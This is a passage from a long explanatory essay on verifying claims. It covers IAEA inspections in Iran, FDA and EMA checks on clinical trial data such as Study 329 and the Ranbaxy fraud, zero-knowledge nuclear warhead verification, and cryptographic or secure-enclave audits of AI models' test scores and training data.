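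The agency estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The full stockpile would contain as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, so the estimate was probably accurate. But the agency aims to check such material every month, and by that standard the estimate is now far out of date.

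By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to all 13 undamaged facilities except an unfinished power station that held no nuclear material. Then the United States and Israel attacked again, and the only reported inspections between then and mid-November were at the Bushehr power station, in June and September. Bushehr had never been the main worry. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained that Iran could plainly host inspectors when it thought a visit was in its interests.

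Commercial satellite images have only partly made up for the lost access. The agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. It also saw activity at bombed enrichment plants, but acknowledged that it could not confirm the purpose without entering them.

The agency wrote in its report of 13 November 2026 that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This doesn't mean it has found a diversion. The uranium may still be in the tunnels, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, described this in June as the widespread impression.

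IAEA chief Grossi told Kelly (2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*) that if inspectors get back in, they will first check whether the seals are intact and whether any material is missing. Intact seals would quickly resolve much of the uncertainty. If seals are broken, inspectors will have to measure everything again, and they may struggle to tell whether missing uranium was taken by someone or buried or scattered by the bombing.

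Iran argues that it cannot restore normal inspections while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The agency answers that Iran's obligations do not depend on the removal of perceived threats. That may well be right legally, but Iran's fear is not absurd, since Israel attacked the day after the board's finding. An enemy can use an accurate declaration to choose targets, so a state may have a reason to withhold one even if it isn't building a bomb.

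In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a response as unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, can veto any Council action.

### What inspectors have that private auditors lack

Treaties give arms inspectors standing rights of access, whereas a company's auditor usually has to negotiate access. The IAEA works under agreements that a state signed before it came under suspicion. The agency's money comes mainly from its member states collectively, so the inspected state can't choose a more lenient inspector, as Gujarat's factories could. A state can still object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

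Inspectors also get help from governments with satellites and spies, which was important in both Iraq and North Korea. A company's auditor might get similar help from whistleblowers or suppliers, but rarely on that scale. Inspectors need to check what governments give them, too. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents supposedly showing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. It was right on both counts, and would have accused Iraq falsely if it had merely passed on what governments supplied.

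Physical evidence is probably the arms inspectors' advantage that is hardest to reproduce elsewhere. Uranium sheds particles, plutonium can be tested to find when it was separated, and enrichment needs buildings and equipment. A deleted test result may leave no such trace. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, much as they can show trucks visiting a tunnel in Isfahan but not why.

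Even with these advantages, inspectors depended on the state to let them in. North Korea refused the inspection that mattered most, Russia ended inspections under New START, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites for 17 months. Iraq gave way only after losing a war. These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often states refuse, and most states allow routine inspections. But routine access is easiest to get from states with little to hide. Inspectors have hardly ever used their stronger powers against states with more to hide. Apart from its attempt in North Korea, the agency's only special inspection was in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to expose its predecessor's secret work.

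A refusal under a treaty is public, so other governments know what the agency asked for, when the state refused and what reason it gave. They can draw their own conclusions, though the war makes Iran's refusal harder to interpret. When a company refuses an auditor's request under a confidential contract, outsiders may never learn that the auditor asked.

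## How drug regulators check data that sponsors collect

A drug company that withholds trial data from its regulator can't legally sell the drug, whereas a state can turn nuclear inspectors away and keep its uranium. In other respects the company, called the sponsor, has most of the advantages of other claimants. It designs the trials, pays the doctors who run them and collects the results. Regulators respond mainly by making the sponsor commit to a plan in advance and by keeping some of the records out of its control.

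### From protocol to approval

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a sponsor must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit a protocol, the plan for the trial. The protocol fixes the number of patients, the doses, the statistical methods and the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. Sponsors also enter most trials in a public register before they enrol patients, a practice called pre-registration. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would make it a condition of publication, and American law has required it for most later-stage drug trials since 2007.

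When sponsors register trials before they know the results, outsiders can notice if a result is missing. Pre-registration also makes it harder for a sponsor to switch outcomes after seeing the data. If a sponsor compares a useless drug with a placebo on 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level by luck.

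Sponsors need not notify the FDA of trials they run entirely abroad, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The FDA's list of trials is therefore incomplete, and a sponsor could in principle leave a failed foreign trial out of its application, although the law requires it to report the trial.

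During the trial, doctors at dozens or hundreds of clinics record each visit in the patient's medical file and copy the relevant facts onto a case report form for the sponsor. In source data verification, a monitor working for the sponsor visits the clinic and compares the forms with the files. This catches copying errors, but they seem to be rare. When Nicole Sheetz and colleagues reviewed 1,168 trials in 2014, they found that source data verification had changed only about 1% of the data. Source data verification is also little use against a doctor who invents the medical file.

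Regulators and drug companies agreed on the current international guideline for running trials, ICH E6(R3), in January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July, and the FDA published it in September. It advises sponsors to focus their checks on the data that matter most to patients' safety and to the trial's result. Under the guideline, a sponsor also should not have exclusive control of the data that clinics enter, because it could then change them without leaving a trace. Inspectors can compare the sponsor's database with a clinic's records, so a sponsor that wanted to alter a result without being caught would need help from the clinic, and probably from many clinics.

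After the trials, the sponsor sends the FDA a dataset with a record for every patient. The agency's statisticians can repeat the main analysis, try other methods and look for patients the sponsor left out. But they can't repeat the trials, and if the records included convincing invented patients, repeating the analysis would reproduce the sponsor's result.

European regulators have traditionally re-analysed less trial data than the FDA and published more of what sponsors submit. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies mainly on the sponsor's clinical study report, a long document containing the sponsor's own tables and analyses. It began a pilot only in 2022 to find out whether its assessors should work with patient-level data. But it has published many of these reports since 2016, with a long interruption around its move from London, so outside researchers can check them. The FDA usually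 publishes its reviewers' assessments of approved drugs instead. The EMA has no inspectors of its own and relies on national agencies to visit trial sites.

### How many sites inspectors visit

FDA inspectors usually visit a clinic after the trial has ended, while the agency is deciding whether to approve the drug. They compare patients' files with the data the sponsor submitted and check that the doctor followed the protocol. No law requires the FDA to inspect any trial site. To choose sites, it uses a tool that ranks the doctors in an application on 23 risk attributes, including the number of patients they enrolled, deaths among those patients and any complaints.

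The inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. For drugs approved in 2008, he put the share at 1.9% of American sites and 0.7% of foreign ones. A current figure is hard to calculate because trial doctors don't have to register with the FDA. GAO reports that one incomplete agency database lists more than 350,000 of these doctors since the 1990s.

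Samples this small are unlikely to catch a single dishonest doctor. Inspectors who visit three of a trial's 100 sites at random have a 3% chance of reaching the only site that invented its data. If half the sites invented data, the chance of reaching at least one of them is 88%. The risk ranking should improve the odds, although a careful fabricator can report numbers that look ordinary, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

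FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* shows how many inspections of trial doctors the agency classified each year, for drugs and other medical products, and how many warranted regulatory action.

| Fiscal year | Inspections of trial doctors | Serious violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 5 (0.9%) |
| 2021 | 437 | 5 (1.1%) |
| 2022 | 504 | 9 (1.8%) |
| 2023 | 681 | 9 (1.3%) |
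| 2024 | 609 | 15 (2.5%) |

These rates are low even though the FDA targets risky sites, but they partly reflect where the agency sets the threshold for a serious rating. Reviewers at its drug centre, rather than the inspectors, decide the final classification. Some of the 15 inspectors whom GAO interviewed were frustrated that problems they had found, such as doctors failing to follow the protocol, did not lead to more serious ratings. If the sponsor wrote a vague protocol, a doctor can also apply it inconsistently without violating it.

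### What the FDA knew and doctors didn't

People who read about a trial may never learn that inspectors found serious problems with it. For *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Seife (2015) gathered documents on 421 inspections that had received the FDA's worst rating. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had redacted so much that he could identify only 101. He matched specific violations to 57 published trials, and in 22 of these the FDA had cited someone for false information. Only three of the 78 articles about the 57 trials mentioned the inspectors' findings, although for 59 of the articles the inspection had ended at least six months before publication.

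Seife's numbers don't measure how common misconduct is, because he started from the worst inspections and depended on what the FDA had failed to black out. One bad site may not matter much in a large trial, and the FDA typically excludes its data. But journal readers can't exclude a site they don't know about, and one site can sometimes change a result. In a large trial of the anticoagulant apixaban, someone at a Chinese site had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

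The FDA inspected 16 sites in RECORD 4, a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. It gave eight sites its worst rating and judged the whole trial unreliable. The journal article on the trial mentions none of this. By June 2015, six systematic reviews and 86 articles had cited it, according to a count by Prescrire, a French drug bulletin.

Sponsors can also keep an entire trial from doctors. Because they must report all their trials to the FDA to get a drug approved, the agency's files can serve as a nearly complete list. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues searched medical journals for 74 trials from these files, which had tested 12 antidepressants on 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and sponsors had published all but one of them. Of the other 36, sponsors left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective and published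 three as negative. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged 51% positive.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The researchers measured each drug's effect as the difference between drug and placebo, in standard deviations.

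| | Older drugs (74 trials) | Newer drugs (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials that sponsors reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Average effect in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% is four trials of 37, a slightly different count from the original paper's three of 36.)

Reporting improved, but sponsors accurately published only seven of the 15 newer negative trials, compared with all 15 of the positive ones. It is less certain that the journals still exaggerated the drugs' effects. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the average effect was 0.33 in both the journals and the FDA files.

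The list of 30 newer antidepressant trials offers some evidence that registration helped. All 22 trials with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form, but sponsors left six of the other eight unpublished. The unregistered trials may have been older, though, from a time when sponsors hid more. Registration also didn't guarantee an honest article. The sponsor of desvenlafaxine pooled two registered negative trials in one paper and used a different method to account for patients who had dropped out. This made the combined result significant. The FDA wasn't misled, because it had the planned analysis of each trial.

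The 2007 law also requires sponsors to post basic results, but Turner and colleagues describe enforcement as lax, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. They caution that journals and lawsuits were pressuring antidepressant makers at the same time, so reporting might have improved without the new rules.

### Study 329

Access to patients' records can change a trial's conclusions as well as expose missing trials. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents in Study 329. It assigned 275 patients to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. The 2001 journal article described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective", but Doshi (2015) reports that a later re-analysis reached the opposite conclusion.

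That re-analysis, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), followed the original protocol. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well below the four points the protocol treated as clinically meaningful. None of the other planned outcomes showed a significant benefit either.

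Le Noury and colleagues didn't need the patients' records to establish this, because their efficacy results matched those in the company's clinical study report. The article had reported success on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The company maintained that it had added them to an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. The researchers repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this but never received any.

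The records mattered more for side effects. The company had classified some suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", which sounds more like moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues reclassified the events from the doctors' original descriptions, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. One of the researchers told IFLScience that they counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour on paroxetine and one on placebo. That is about 12% of the paroxetine group and 1% of the placebo group.

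Most of the descriptions were in an appendix to GSK's report, but the researchers noticed that it omitted some events. After negotiations, the company let them read all 275 case report forms, about 77,000 pages, through a remote desktop so slow that in practice only one person could do the work. They reviewed 93 forms, mostly those of patients who had dropped out, and found 50 side effects missing from the company's lists, 23 of them in paroxetine patients. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms, with no obvious pattern.

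The new classification required judgement, and two of the researchers had worked for people suing drug companies, one as an expert witness in paroxetine cases. The team also chose not to run statistical tests on the side effects. But the FDA had already reached a similar conclusion from much more data. In 2004 it had specialists at Columbia University reclassify possible suicidal events in 24 antidepressant trials with more than 4,400 young patients, again without knowing who had taken what. The reclassified data showed suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% on placebo, and the FDA ordered its strongest warning added to the labels.

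The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents. David Healy, one of the researchers who later reanalysed Study 329, cites FDA documents on his blog showing that GSK, the drug's maker, told the agency the trial was negative and that the agency agreed. The journal article on the trial misled doctors, who may prescribe a drug to patients it isn't approved for. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents.

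The journal attached its first warning to the article in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal was still reviewing the article that April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

### False data that passed review

Study 329 mostly involved real records that the company presented badly. Reviewers have more difficulty with false data, which the Indian generic manufacturer Ranbaxy submitted for years. To show that a medicine keeps its strength on the shelf, a manufacturer stores samples and tests them at set intervals. Ranbaxy reported that tests were months apart when its staff had carried them out on the same day or within a few days of each other.

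Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy manager, found widespread falsification in 2004, when his boss asked him to compare the company's applications with its records. He left and contacted the FDA in 2005. Inspections, import bans and a long investigation followed, and in 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company paid a total of $500 million.

A reviewer reading Ranbaxy's applications would have seen plausible results and dates. An inspector could have exposed the fraud without the whistleblower, Dinesh Thakur, by comparing those dates with the laboratory's logs. But a factory has thousands of records, and Thakur could tell the FDA which ones to distrust. The FDA also has routine channels for complaints about clinical research. According to GAO, the FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 reports of possible violations a year, mostly from the ethics boards that oversee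 trials.

In May 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with a fatal muscle disease. A month later its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the agency that someone had manipulated data from mouse tests the company had used to compare the strength of two versions of the product. AveXis had known of the allegation since March, before the approval. Novartis said it had wanted to investigate before telling the agency.

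The FDA concluded that the manipulation affected only a small part of the application. It left the drug on the market because the evidence from treated children was unaffected. Reviewers were unlikely to catch the problem from the submitted figures alone, because they would have needed the laboratory's original mouse records and a reason to check that test. As with Ranbaxy, the information came from inside the company, although AveXis eventually reported it itself.

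Spanish inspectors found irregularities in the data and weaknesses in the computer systems of Synapse Labs, an Indian contract laboratory that tested generic drugs for many manufacturers. The laboratory mainly ran bioequivalence studies, in which volunteers take the brand-name drug and the generic on separate occasions and give blood samples after each. Regulators generally accept the generic if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' blood levels lies between 80% and 125%. In December 2023 the EMA recommended suspending most of the more than 400 generic medicines that Synapse had tested, because they had no other adequate evidence of equivalence. The FDA rejected Synapse's studies in June 2024 and told manufacturers to repeat them elsewhere.

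Statistical review can sometimes catch this kind of laboratory too. A laboratory can guarantee a good result by taking blood samples from volunteers who were given the brand-name drug and relabelling them as samples for the generic, but the two sets of measurements will then match far more closely than a person's blood levels normally do on two different days. A statistician with the figures for each volunteer can search for these near-copies. In 2021 the FDA rejected studies from two other Indian laboratories, Synchron and Panexcell, after inspecting them and analysing data from several applications. Smaller changes that imitate natural variation would be harder to find.

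When GAO reported in 2024, the FDA had less power over bioequivalence studies than over other trials. Its regulations for these studies lacked some basic requirements, including that laboratories follow the study protocol, which limited its ability to cite serious violations. The FDA had begun to revise the regulations. In fiscal 2024, it classified 137 inspections of bioequivalence studies and rated only one as serious.

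### Inspection policy up to 2026

The FDA's inspections of drug research fell to 537 in fiscal 2022, 45% below their 2017 peak (Government Executive, 2024). Officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. The agency had only about 100 inspectors for this work, and new ones can take up to a year to be ready to inspect alone. Research inspections of all kinds rose from around 650 in fiscal 2021 to more than 1,000 in both 2024 and 2025, according to *FDA BIMO inspection trends* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

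During the pandemic the FDA also began to examine some records remotely. It completed 75 of these assessments in fiscal 2024, but they are voluntary, and the agency doesn't regard them as equivalent to a visit. In 2022 Congress ordered the agency to issue guidance on research inspections, and the agency issued the final version in December 2025. Akin, another law firm, describes the guidance as largely about communication.

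Enforcement still falls mainly on the doctors who run trials at individual sites. They received all ten warning letters that the FDA sent over research inspections in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells. This is partly because the FDA inspects them far more often. In fiscal 2024 it classified 609 inspections of trial doctors, compared with 99 of sponsors and the contractors that run trials for them. It rated the findings from one of those 99 as serious.

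The FDA has made a larger change to its factory inspections. Foreign manufacturers often had weeks of warning before a visit, while American ones usually had none. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot in India and China. Surprise visits make it harder for a company to tidy its records beforehand, but inspectors still have to work out which records to compare. In the Ranbaxy case, Thakur told them which ones to compare.

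## Proving a claim without handing over the data

Drug regulators can demand a sponsor's records, but some claimants won't show their data to any outsider. A nuclear state keeps its warhead designs secret even from treaty inspectors, and an AI company may refuse to give its weights to an auditor. Cryptographers, and physicists working on warheads, have looked for ways to confirm one fact about secret data without revealing anything else.

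### Is the object a warhead?

New START's inspectors only counted the covered objects on a missile. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads from storage, inspectors would also have to confirm that each object was a real warhead, because a state could otherwise scrap dummies and keep its weapons. A detailed radiation measurement could confirm this, but it would also reveal the warhead's design.

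*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) describes two ways to test whether an object is a real warhead. The attribute approach checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system between 1996 and 2002. Its weakness is that the host, the state that owns the warheads, knows exactly which properties a fake needs. The template approach compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. It is harder to fool, but its measurements reveal more about the warhead.

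The usual way to protect the measurements is an information barrier, a sealed computer that analyses them and shows only a green or red light. The host fears that a computer supplied by the inspector would secretly store or transmit the data, while the inspector fears that one supplied by the host would show green whatever it measured. Even if they build it together, the host will probably keep it until the inspection and could tamper with it.

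Glaser and his co-authors wanted a measurement that the inspector could see in full without learning anything secret. They illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If each bucket holds 1,030, the bags are equal, but Bob can't tell whether each bag held 30 or 130 because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If the bags are unequal, Alice has to rig a pair to hide the difference, and there is only a one in ten chance that Bob leaves that pair out of his check.

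### Preloaded detectors

The version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors behind it. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form behind them. Without further precautions, the bubble counts would form a picture of the warhead, much like an X-ray.

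The two sides first agree how many bubbles each detector should show with nothing in the beam, say 1,200. The host then prepares the detectors in private. If the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 800 bubbles at one position, the host exposes that detector to neutrons beforehand until it holds 400. It does the same at every other position, so the preloaded bubbles form a negative of the warhead's image.

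The host brings one covered set of detectors for each object, including the reference, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind which object. After the exposure, a detector behind a genuine warhead has 1,200 bubbles, 400 from before the exposure and 800 from it. Every other detector in the set also has 1,200. The inspector could have predicted this uniform result, so she learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to add 950 bubbles at the same position, the total is 1,350 and the inspector rejects it.

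The random variation in the counts doesn't reveal the design either. Bubble counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of their average, here about 35, and the total fluctuates by the same amount regardless of how much comes from the preload. The detectors have no electronics that either side could rig or bug. The inspector can take away some of the host's detectors for testing and, after a successful inspection, re-test used ones without exposing secrets.

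A dishonest host could preload a set with 250 bubbles instead of 400 to match the fake, but it doesn't know where the inspector will put that set. With one fake and one reference warhead, half the time she will put it behind the reference, where the count will be only 1,050. The host's chance of going undetected five times in a row is 1 in 32.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate the host's best odds of passing off fakes when there are more objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. If there are ten objects, and a mismatched object and preload pass the test 10% of the time, the host does best by presenting nine fakes with nine matching preloads. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector pairs everything as the host hopes, and otherwise a 10% chance that the host passes anyway, so its overall chance of passing is 19%.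 Further rounds would reduce this.

The researchers also built a small version of the system. Aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood stood in for the warhead, with a row of seven detectors behind them. When the hidden pattern of cubes matched the reference, the counts were consistent with a flat result (P = 0.47). Reversing the pattern, or adding or removing a steel cube, produced an unmistakable mismatch. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one produced a much weaker mismatch (P = 0.013), and an inspector who rejected objects only below P = 0.01 would have accepted that fake. The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it tested the principle more than a usable instrument. In the earlier paper's simulations, the method had detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core.

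Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the protocol proves only that the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers. To rule this out, inspectors need a reference warhead they trust, perhaps one they choose from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. They then have to guard that warhead between inspections with seals and cameras, which brings back the IAEA's problem of maintaining continuity of knowledge.

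Marleau and colleagues also worry that an accident could leak secrets. If someone places a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the detectors show its edges. If the neutron source fails, they show the whole preload, a negative image of the warhead. Philippe and colleagues see this leakage as a useful deterrent, because a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets. But an honest host runs some of the same risk and may well refuse to accept it. Each measurement could also take tens of minutes to hours, so the inspector can't simply repeat the test hundreds of times.

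### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Digital data are easier to work with because copies are exact and tests take little effort to repeat. Suppose an AI developer wants to prove, without showing anyone its model's weights, that the model scored 92% on an auditor's test of 1,000 questions.

The developer starts with a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. It adds a long random number to the weights file, hashes the two together and publishes the result, so it can't substitute other weights later. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, if the commitment were to a test score, someone could find the score by hashing every whole number from 0 to 100 and looking for a match.

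The auditor commits to the questions and correct answers in the same way. If the developer commits before seeing the questions, it can't train the model on them. If the auditor also commits before seeing any results, it can't pick questions afterwards to make the model look bad. These commitments don't yet verify the score.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the score. The auditor reveals the questions to the developer, which runs the test and produces a short file. The file proves that the developer knows a set of weights and a test that match the two published fingerprints, and that a model with those weights answers 920 of the test's 1,000 questions correctly. Anyone can check the file, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

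To build the proof, software turns the computation into a huge table of whole numbers that have to obey simple rules. Some operations need rewriting, such as division, which isn't directly available. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3, rounded down, the developer fills in a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. The rules require that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is smaller than 5.

Checking every row would take far too long and would reveal the weights. The developer therefore encodes the table as polynomials, commits to them and proves that they satisfy the rules at a randomly chosen point. One check is enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and the point comes from around 10^76 possibilities, so even a single wrong entry in the table will almost certainly break the rules there. A hash of the commitments determines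 the point, so the developer can't know it while filling in the table. Random numbers added to the polynomials hide the table's contents.

The same tools may help verify nuclear warhead treaties. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype in which states commit to their warhead records and prove treaty compliance without revealing operational details. The prototype combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely on the other's choice of function. This partly solves the old dispute over whose equipment to trust, but the prototype can't prove that a record corresponds to a real warhead.

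### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can verify the 92% claim with less computation, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the hardware. The enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose encrypted memory even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It uses remote attestation to prove which program it is running. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key designed to be impossible to extract. An outsider then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

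*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an enclave starts with published software and creates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then use the key to send in the weights and the test, respectively. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log similar to those for web certificates. The developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can safely reuse them, unlike in the zero-knowledge version.

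However, an attacker who breaks the enclave could forge a score or steal the weights, and researchers have found several ways to break enclaves, including some that exploit computer memory. In the Attestable Audits prototype, users also have to trust Amazon, which supplied the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware. An attacker would then have to break every enclave the auditor relies on to forge a score, but could still steal the weights by breaking any one of them.

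### What researchers have done with AI models

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZKAudit, a system that proves how a developer trained a model as well as what the model does. The developer commits to its training data, proves that training on this data produced the committed weights, and then answers auditors' questions about the data or the weights. The largest models they tried were versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with at most about 3.5 million weights.

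The researchers estimated costs from computing time at cloud prices. Proving that a set of 1,020 flower photographs contained nothing too similar to a copyright holder's images would cost $108. Auditing how a small film recommender's recommendations would change if its inputs changed would cost $8,456, mainly because the developer has to prove two training runs. They compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit, but a financial audit covers a whole company rather than one property of one small model.

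In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proved test results for several kinds of model, the largest of which was a small language model called nanoGPT. Their method needs a separate proof for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes.

Later systems can handle larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, with its own lighter protocol. In the lighter protocol, the developer commits to all the intermediate values in a computation and reveals only those along one path through the network. The table compares the resources the two systems require.

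| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step on one image (ZKAudit) | MobileNet v2, about 3.5 million weights | 48–328 s | 0.01 s |
| One run of a language model (zkLLM) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| One run, lighter protocol | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.006 s | 0.012 s |

At zkLLM's speed, proving one run for each of the 1,000 questions would take about four and a half days. Leading open models have hundreds of billions of weights. If proving time rose in proportion to size, a single run of a model 100 times larger than Llama 2 would take about 11 hours to prove. The lighter protocol is tens of thousands of times faster, but its proofs are at least nine times larger. It relies on an assumption about how models behave instead of zkLLM's cryptographic guarantee, and it reveals some of the weights.

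Developers can also split the work of proving among many machines. *NanoZK* (2026) allows this by proving each layer of a model separately, and each layer's proof is only about 7 kilobytes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces a certificate about the outcome of training in 41 to 59 seconds, and an auditor can check it in less than half a second. But its benchmark used synthetic inputs, so it measured how long the arithmetic takes without testing the certificate on a real training run.

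Enclaves can already run larger tests. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in an enclave on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At these speeds, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, roughly 48 times the $0.12 cost on the graphics processor, which would take about eight minutes. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the difference to perhaps five times.

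The compression also weakens the result, because the enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full model but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Their rates of toxic replies were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but a rare dangerous behaviour could appear in only one of them.

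*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only cryptography, and enclaves where they trust the hardware. For a large language model, an enclave currently seems more practical, provided the auditor trusts the hardware's manufacturer.

### Proving what a model learned from

An auditor may also want to know whether a developer trained its model on dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check this that takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. However, the developer must trust the auditor enough to hand over its training data, training code and the checkpoints it saved during training.

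The auditor could repeat part of the training between two checkpoints and compare the results, but repeating the whole run would take too much computation. Choi and colleagues instead use the tendency of a model to predict its most recent training data unusually well for a short time. They measure the model's error on a piece of text and subtract this from its average error on text it wasn't trained on. In experiments with GPT-2 and models from the Pythia family, the largest of which had a billion weights, the difference was usually greatest at the checkpoint just after the model had trained on the text. If a developer invents a checkpoint or lists data it didn't use, this peak should be missing.

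The same effect gives a rough upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor measures how much the model's memory of unseen texts improved between two checkpoints, and finds the level below which 10% of those texts fall. If only 3% of the declared training texts fall below that level, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the declared texts. These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

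Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics and accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few items. The memory test is also better at finding data that the developer declared but didn't use than data it used but didn't declare. A developer hiding dangerous training material would probably leave it undeclared, and to catch this the auditor may have to repeat the part of training that used the material.

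### Whether the committed data were genuine

A commitment keeps the claimant from changing the data later without detection, but it doesn't show that the data are true. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against someone who manipulates the data before committing to them. Ranbaxy could have committed to its invented test dates and then produced a valid proof that its medicines' shelf life followed from them.

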